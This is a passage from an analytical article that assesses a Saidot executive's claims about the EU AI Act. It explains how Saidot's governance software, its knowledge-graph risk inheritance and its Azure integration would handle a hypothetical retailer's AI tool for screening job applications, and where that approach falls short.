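Asked whether Europe could compete with the US and China under the AI Act, she said the new rules might limit competition but were not a major threat. One of her reasons was that the Act regulates only high-risk AI. This is too narrow and contradicts her previous answer, in which she mentioned rules for foundation (general-purpose) models. The Act also bans some practices and requires transparency from chatbots, as The Stack, a technology news site, had reported that August. KVK tells Dutch businesses that companies that only use AI must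 train their staff and check whether the law covers their application.

She probably meant to reassure people that the law doesn't affect most AI, which is true. But anyone who took her literally would have prepared first for the high-risk rules, which the EU has postponed. The bans, the rules for general-purpose models and most of the transparency duties already apply.

Another reason she gave was that the main American companies had indicated they would comply. When the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models opened for signature in the summer of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. This mostly supports her claim, but only weakly, because a company can sign the code and still break the law, and Meta has to obey the Act even without signing.

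She thought the real danger to Europe was its lack of resources for developing the best AI models, which could restrict both AI use and innovation. In a 2026 survey by DIHK, the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry, most companies said they depended heavily or completely on hardware, cloud services or AI from outside the EU. This is consistent with her view but does not show that money and computing power matter more than regulation. DIHK also blames bureaucracy and legal uncertainty, and wants the EU to remove overlapping obligations.

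Siivonen was less reassuring about small companies, which she expected to find compliance costly. She warned that failing to comply could damage their reputations but did not mention fines, which according to The Stack range from €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide annual turnover up to €35 million or 7%. Hacker and colleagues also heard in interviews that the Act places a disproportionate burden on smaller companies, especially through its documentation requirements. Some interviewees expected companies to avoid high-risk products altogether, although others saw compliance as a competitive advantage.

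The German AI Association, an industry group, supported that study. The interviews took place before any high-risk duty had taken effect, so they record what companies fear, and the actual cost of the high-risk rules is still unknown. Siivonen's warning is most convincing for a start-up that develops a high-risk system, such as a recruitment tool, and less so for a shop that uses a chatbot, which has much less to pay for.

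Her doubts about whether every EU country would apply the rules in the same way have held up best. Hacker and colleagues reported in late 2025 that many countries were late in setting up their supervisory authorities, and the foreword to their study warned of fragmentation. Finland divided supervision among several authorities, coordinated by the transport and communications agency Traficom. In a Finnish parliamentary debate on 10 December 2025 (*Punkt i protokollet PR 125/2025 rd*, 2025), the Green MP Hanna Holopainen objected that Traficom would get no extra resources for the work while facing cuts of about €14 million a year. The agency itself had warned that this carried significant risks.

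A country with a poorly funded authority will probably supervise companies less closely than one with a well-funded authority. So far, the evidence shows only that countries are unevenly prepared. Decisions on similar cases in different countries are needed to show whether companies are treated unequally. The problem should affect general-purpose models less, because the Commission supervises those rules itself.

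Green's last question about the Act was how it would adapt to changes in AI. In the printed answer, Siivonen said that tools were improving as AI developed and discussed Saidot's new collaboration with Microsoft. The answer opens with almost the same words as her previous one, on whether companies had enough tools to test their AI, so the two answers may have been mixed up in editing.

Steve Bates, the chief information security officer at the software company Aurum Solutions, had already raised the same question when the Act entered into force. He told The Stack that the law might be out of date before many of its provisions applied. The EU has since changed it fairly quickly. The Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, and by the following summer the EU had adopted the new deadlines and the ban on sexual deepfakes. Better compliance software can help companies keep up with such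 changes, but lawmakers still have to decide what the rules should be.

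## How Saidot's software turns the AI Act into tasks

Siivonen, who ran sales and marketing for one of the compliance tools, told Green at Slush that such tools were available but "their number and effectiveness are still growing", Nordic Startup News reported.

Saidot sells two connected products, which the company describes in *Saidot Reviews* on the software comparison site G2. Saidot Governance holds the customer's AI inventory and the work that follows from it. Saidot Library contains more than 260 AI risks, 620 controls and 110 policies, with risk analyses of over 100 AI models and products. A control is a measure that reduces a named risk, such as human review or a test before release. The Library also tracks changes to regulations and to other suppliers' models and products, according to *Saidot AI Governance Platform*, an entry in CybersecTools' directory of security software.

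The software directory GetApp lists a plan for small companies at 1,000 a month for up to two AI systems, and Software Advice, a similar directory, gives the price in euros. That comes to €12,000 a year, and the company's staff would still have to do much of the work. Software like this is part of the cost of compliance, which Siivonen expected to be high for small companies.

### The knowledge graph

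Saidot stores its records in a knowledge graph, a database that also stores the links between records. If ten of a company's systems use the same language model, the model has a single record linked to all ten. When someone learns of a new fault in the model, the software can follow those links and flag every affected system. In a spreadsheet with one row per system, that person would have to find and edit ten rows.

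Saidot calls this inheritance. A system takes on the known risks of the models, products and datasets it uses, and can take on their controls too. Researchers have built similar tools. *Usage Governance Advisor* (2024) describes a graph that links an intended use to a model, the model to its assessments, and the assessment results to measures that would reduce the risks. *AI Risk Atlas* (2025) uses a graph to connect different lists of AI risks, so that a company following two frameworks can see where they overlap.

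According to Saidot's description on G2, every system that uses a model "updates automatically" when the model's risks change. This means that the system's record is updated, while the system itself runs as before until somebody changes it or switches it off.

Inheritance also works better for risks from the model itself than for risks that depend on how it is used. In Sama's podcast episode *Saidot CEO Meeri Haataja* (2024), Haataja said most risk comes from how and where people use AI. Every customer can get a library's warning that a model sometimes invents facts, but each customer has to add what they use the model for, such as planning lunch menus or summarising medical records.

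### The Microsoft integration

In November 2024 Saidot announced that customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud service would be able to connect their model registries to its platform from December. A model registry is a technical list of the AI models available to a company's developers. Once a company has imported its models, it can give each one an owner and rules for its use, and link it to risks, datasets and the systems that use it. A change in any of these can prompt a new review.

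The integration addresses an organisational problem as much as a technical one. Developers know which models they use, lawyers and risk managers know what the company has to prove, and the two groups often keep separate records. Haataja said many data scientists struggled to connect their everyday model work with the company's wider risk and compliance work. Siivonen said the integration made governance "practical and efficient" and gave technical and business teams the tools to work together.

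Microsoft extended the connection to testing the following spring. Sameki (2025) explains in *How Azure AI Foundry and Partners Simplify Governance Without Slowing Developers Down* that Saidot produces a test plan based on a system's risks, developers run the tests in Azure, and the results go back to Saidot. Compliance staff can then approve the system, ask for changes or order another review. Microsoft offered similar connections to Saidot's competitor Credo AI and to its own compliance product.

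This supports Siivonen's claim for companies that build their own systems on Azure, since their compliance staff no longer have to copy model names and test results by hand. A company that buys finished AI products gains much less, because the models are in the supplier's registry, not its own.

### An example: screening job applications

A furniture retailer with 400 employees might, for example, buy a tool to rank applicants for jobs in its shops from a supplier that built it on another company's language model. The retailer could use Saidot to prepare for the high-risk rules due in December 2027.

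The head of recruitment starts by adding the tool to the inventory and linking it to the language model and to the applications it reads. To be useful, the entry needs more than a label such as "CV screener". Information Age's *The AI inventory is the EU AI Act artefact most teams underestimate* recommends also recording details such as the supplier, the business and technical owners, the intended purpose, the point at which a person reviews the output, and the date of the last review. The finished entry contains a description of the tool and the name of someone who can answer questions about it.

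Next, the retailer classifies the tool. Saidot offers automated classification, and this case is fairly easy. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, the European Commission's draft guidelines treat tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates as high-risk. *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) explains that a tool may still be high-risk when a recruiter makes the final choice, if it materially influences that choice. The retailer records the classification, the reasons for it and its own role as deployer.

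The table divides the duties between the supplier, as provider, and the retailer. It draws on Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* for instructions, data and logs, and on Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) for incidents. The last column lists records the retailer could sensibly keep, some of which go beyond what the Act requires.

| Duty | Supplier (provider) | Retailer (deployer) | Record in the retailer's inventory |
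|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | Assesses the tool against the Act and registers it in the EU database | Checks that the supplier has done so | The supplier's declaration of conformity |
| Instructions | Writes them | Follows them | The current instructions and the names of staff who have read them |
| Data | Manages the data used to develop the tool | Ensures that data under its control is relevant and representative | A description of the application form |
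| Human oversight | Designs the tool so that people can oversee it | Appoints competent people to do this | Their names, training and authority to overrule the ranking |
| Logs | Builds in automatic logging | Keeps the logs it controls | Where the logs are and when staff may delete them |
| Serious incidents | Investigates and reports them | Tells the supplier first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities | The incident report and the time of each notice |
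| Applicants | Gives the retailer the information it needs | Tells applicants that it uses the tool | The text of the notice |

The retailer then turns to the risks. Saidot's software would suggest some from the Library, such as bias in recruitment, and others that the tool inherits from the language model. Staff can rate each one for likelihood and impact. The head of recruitment adds a risk from her own experience: the tool may mark down people with career gaps, including parents who stayed at home with small children. The retailer then has a list of risks with scores and the reasons for them.

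The retailer chooses two controls for that risk. Before the launch, an analyst will submit pairs of invented applications, identical except for a career gap, and compare their rankings. Afterwards, a recruiter will read 20 low-ranked applications every week. Each control has an owner and a deadline, which makes the duty of human oversight a scheduled task.

Doing these tasks produces the evidence. The analyst uploads the test results, the recruiter records what she found, and the supplier sends its documents. Internal or outside reviewers can complete their assessment in Saidot's software, and the retailer can export a report for an auditor. If the retailer later buys a second tool from the same supplier, it can reuse some of this evidence.

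Six months later, the supplier replaces the language model with a newer one. Once the change reaches Saidot's records, the software flags the screening tool and the retailer reopens its assessment. The analyst repeats the paired test, because the old results describe a model the retailer no longer uses. Both assessments are dated, so they show what the retailer knew at each point.

If the tool is exempt as an older system, the change could also end that exemption. The retailer would need advice on whether a new model counts as a significant change to the design.

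A change the retailer makes itself could have a larger effect. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) explains that a company can become a provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or giving another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. If the retailer used its general office chatbot to rank job applicants, it could take on the supplier's duties as well as its own. Someone would also have to correct the chatbot's entry, which would still list it as an "office assistant".

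### Where the method breaks down

The retailer's assessment began because the head of recruitment reported the tool. If a shop manager pastes job applications into a chatbot on a private account, neither the inventory nor an import of models from Azure will show it. Companies can also lose track of systems they build themselves. Microsoft told ITPro, in *Microsoft unveils Foundry overhaul for managing, optimizing AI agents*, that some customers now have a thousand AI applications and do not know who created them.

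A tool is harder to classify when it does less than rank people. Ropes & Gray's *Computer Says You're Hired, Fired, Promoted* describes the boundary between assistance and high-risk use as fluid. A tool may cross it if managers approve whatever it recommends. This depends on how busy recruiters use the tool in practice, which a questionnaire completed before the purchase cannot establish. The Act also exempts some systems with a listed purpose if they pose no significant risk, for example because they do only a narrow procedural task. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) advises employers to rely on this exemption narrowly and to have good evidence for it.

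Companies have needed lawyers to work out which role they have under the Act. Endal and colleagues describe Unique AI, a Swiss company whose platform helps banks and insurers build AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks on their own. The company obtained a legal opinion and concluded that it could have different roles depending on how each client used the platform. White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) calls the law vague in key areas and says even experts understand it inconsistently. Software can present the right questions and store the answers, but a wrong answer about a company's role does more damage in a connected system, because every later task follows from it.

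Until the technical standards appear, Saidot's templates for the high-risk rules must also be based largely on the company's own interpretation of the law. The retailer could complete every step and later learn that the official standard requires a different test.

Endal and colleagues report that customers often cannot thoroughly assess a system they have bought because the supplier tells them too little. One IT company in their study struggled to get documents from OpenAI that it thought it needed, but they turned out to be unnecessary for compliance. One co-author works for Trail, a compliance company that advised the IT company.

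Public documents do not provide the missing details. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a review by the Irish research group AIAL, examined 80 training-data summaries that makers of general-purpose models had published under the Act and found vague and incomplete information. Haataja has said that risks from outside suppliers are much greater with generative AI. Saidot's analyses of popular models may help its customers, but the company cannot analyse what suppliers keep secret.

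Saidot uses automation to keep records up to date. In Velatir's *Why and how to build AI trust through governance and control*, a joint statement by the two companies, Saidot argues that suppliers may change their models without notice. Its software therefore has triggers that start a new risk assessment or check of the controls when a model, dataset or component changes. According to Software Advice, the platform can also receive reports from AI systems while they are running.

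This is a good solution to a weakness of spreadsheets, which depend on someone remembering to update them. But nothing will trigger an update if the retailer's supplier changes the model without telling anyone and nobody else notices. The record will then be wrong even though it looks current.

Triggers cannot show that a check was done well, either. The recruiter who should read 20 applications a week could tick the box after reading two, and the record would look the same. The joint statement gives an example of unchecked work from Tromsø, a Norwegian municipality, where staff used ChatGPT to write whole sections of an official report. The report contained invented sources, and the project leader had told the chatbot that no further quality control was necessary. Even if an inventory had listed ChatGPT and the municipality's rules for using it, he could still have typed that instruction.

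Saidot and Velatir accept that knowing about AI use is not enough. Velatir sells software that holds back an AI system's output until a qualified person approves it. This would have made the project leader's shortcut harder, but a tired colleague could still have approved the text unread.

### Evidence that governance software works

No independent study from 2025 or 2026 appears to show whether AI governance software improves compliance or reduces harm. Published accounts from Saidot's customers are also scarce. G2 and Software Advice had no user reviews of it, and the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, where users can submit examples of their work with Saidot, lists none.

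The existing accounts come from companies with something to sell. Vivicta's *AI governance as an enabler for scaling enterprise AI* (2026), a 26-minute webinar presented with Saidot, describes how Vivicta introduced AI governance in its own organisation. Vivicta sells Saidot's platform. Sameki, who works for Microsoft, writes only that the joint workflow "can make it easier" to meet legal requirements.

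Evidence is lacking partly because regulators have not yet enforced the high-risk rules, so nobody can compare the records of companies that passed an inspection with those of companies that failed. Researchers could study harm sooner by following similar employers with and without such software and counting how many found a biased screening tool before it had rejected people unfairly.

For now, the case for the software rests on common sense, which supports only part of it. A company cannot check AI systems it does not know it uses, and it is more likely to get a task done if the task has a named owner. A firm with two AI systems could probably keep the same records in a spreadsheet without Saidot, but a graph would be much more useful to a bank with hundreds of systems that share the same models.

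### The inventory and the public register

The retailer's inventory would contain most of what Helsinki and Amsterdam put in their registers, plus the results of the paired test, the kind of information Amsterdam left out of its entry on holiday lets. Because only colleagues and auditors would read the inventory, a manager may be willing to write in it that a tool marks down people with career gaps.

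But the applicants would not see any of this. They would be told only that the retailer uses AI, whereas a driver in Helsinki can look up the parking chatbot's weaknesses. The EU database would list the tool but not the retailer's use of it.

Saidot's software could narrow this gap, since it already produces transparency reports from the records in the inventory. CybersecTools describes these as documents for audits. The retailer could publish one, though its lawyers might advise against it if the report mentioned a failed bias test. An applicant who suspected the tool had marked her down for years spent at home with her children would probably need a regulator or court to obtain the test results.
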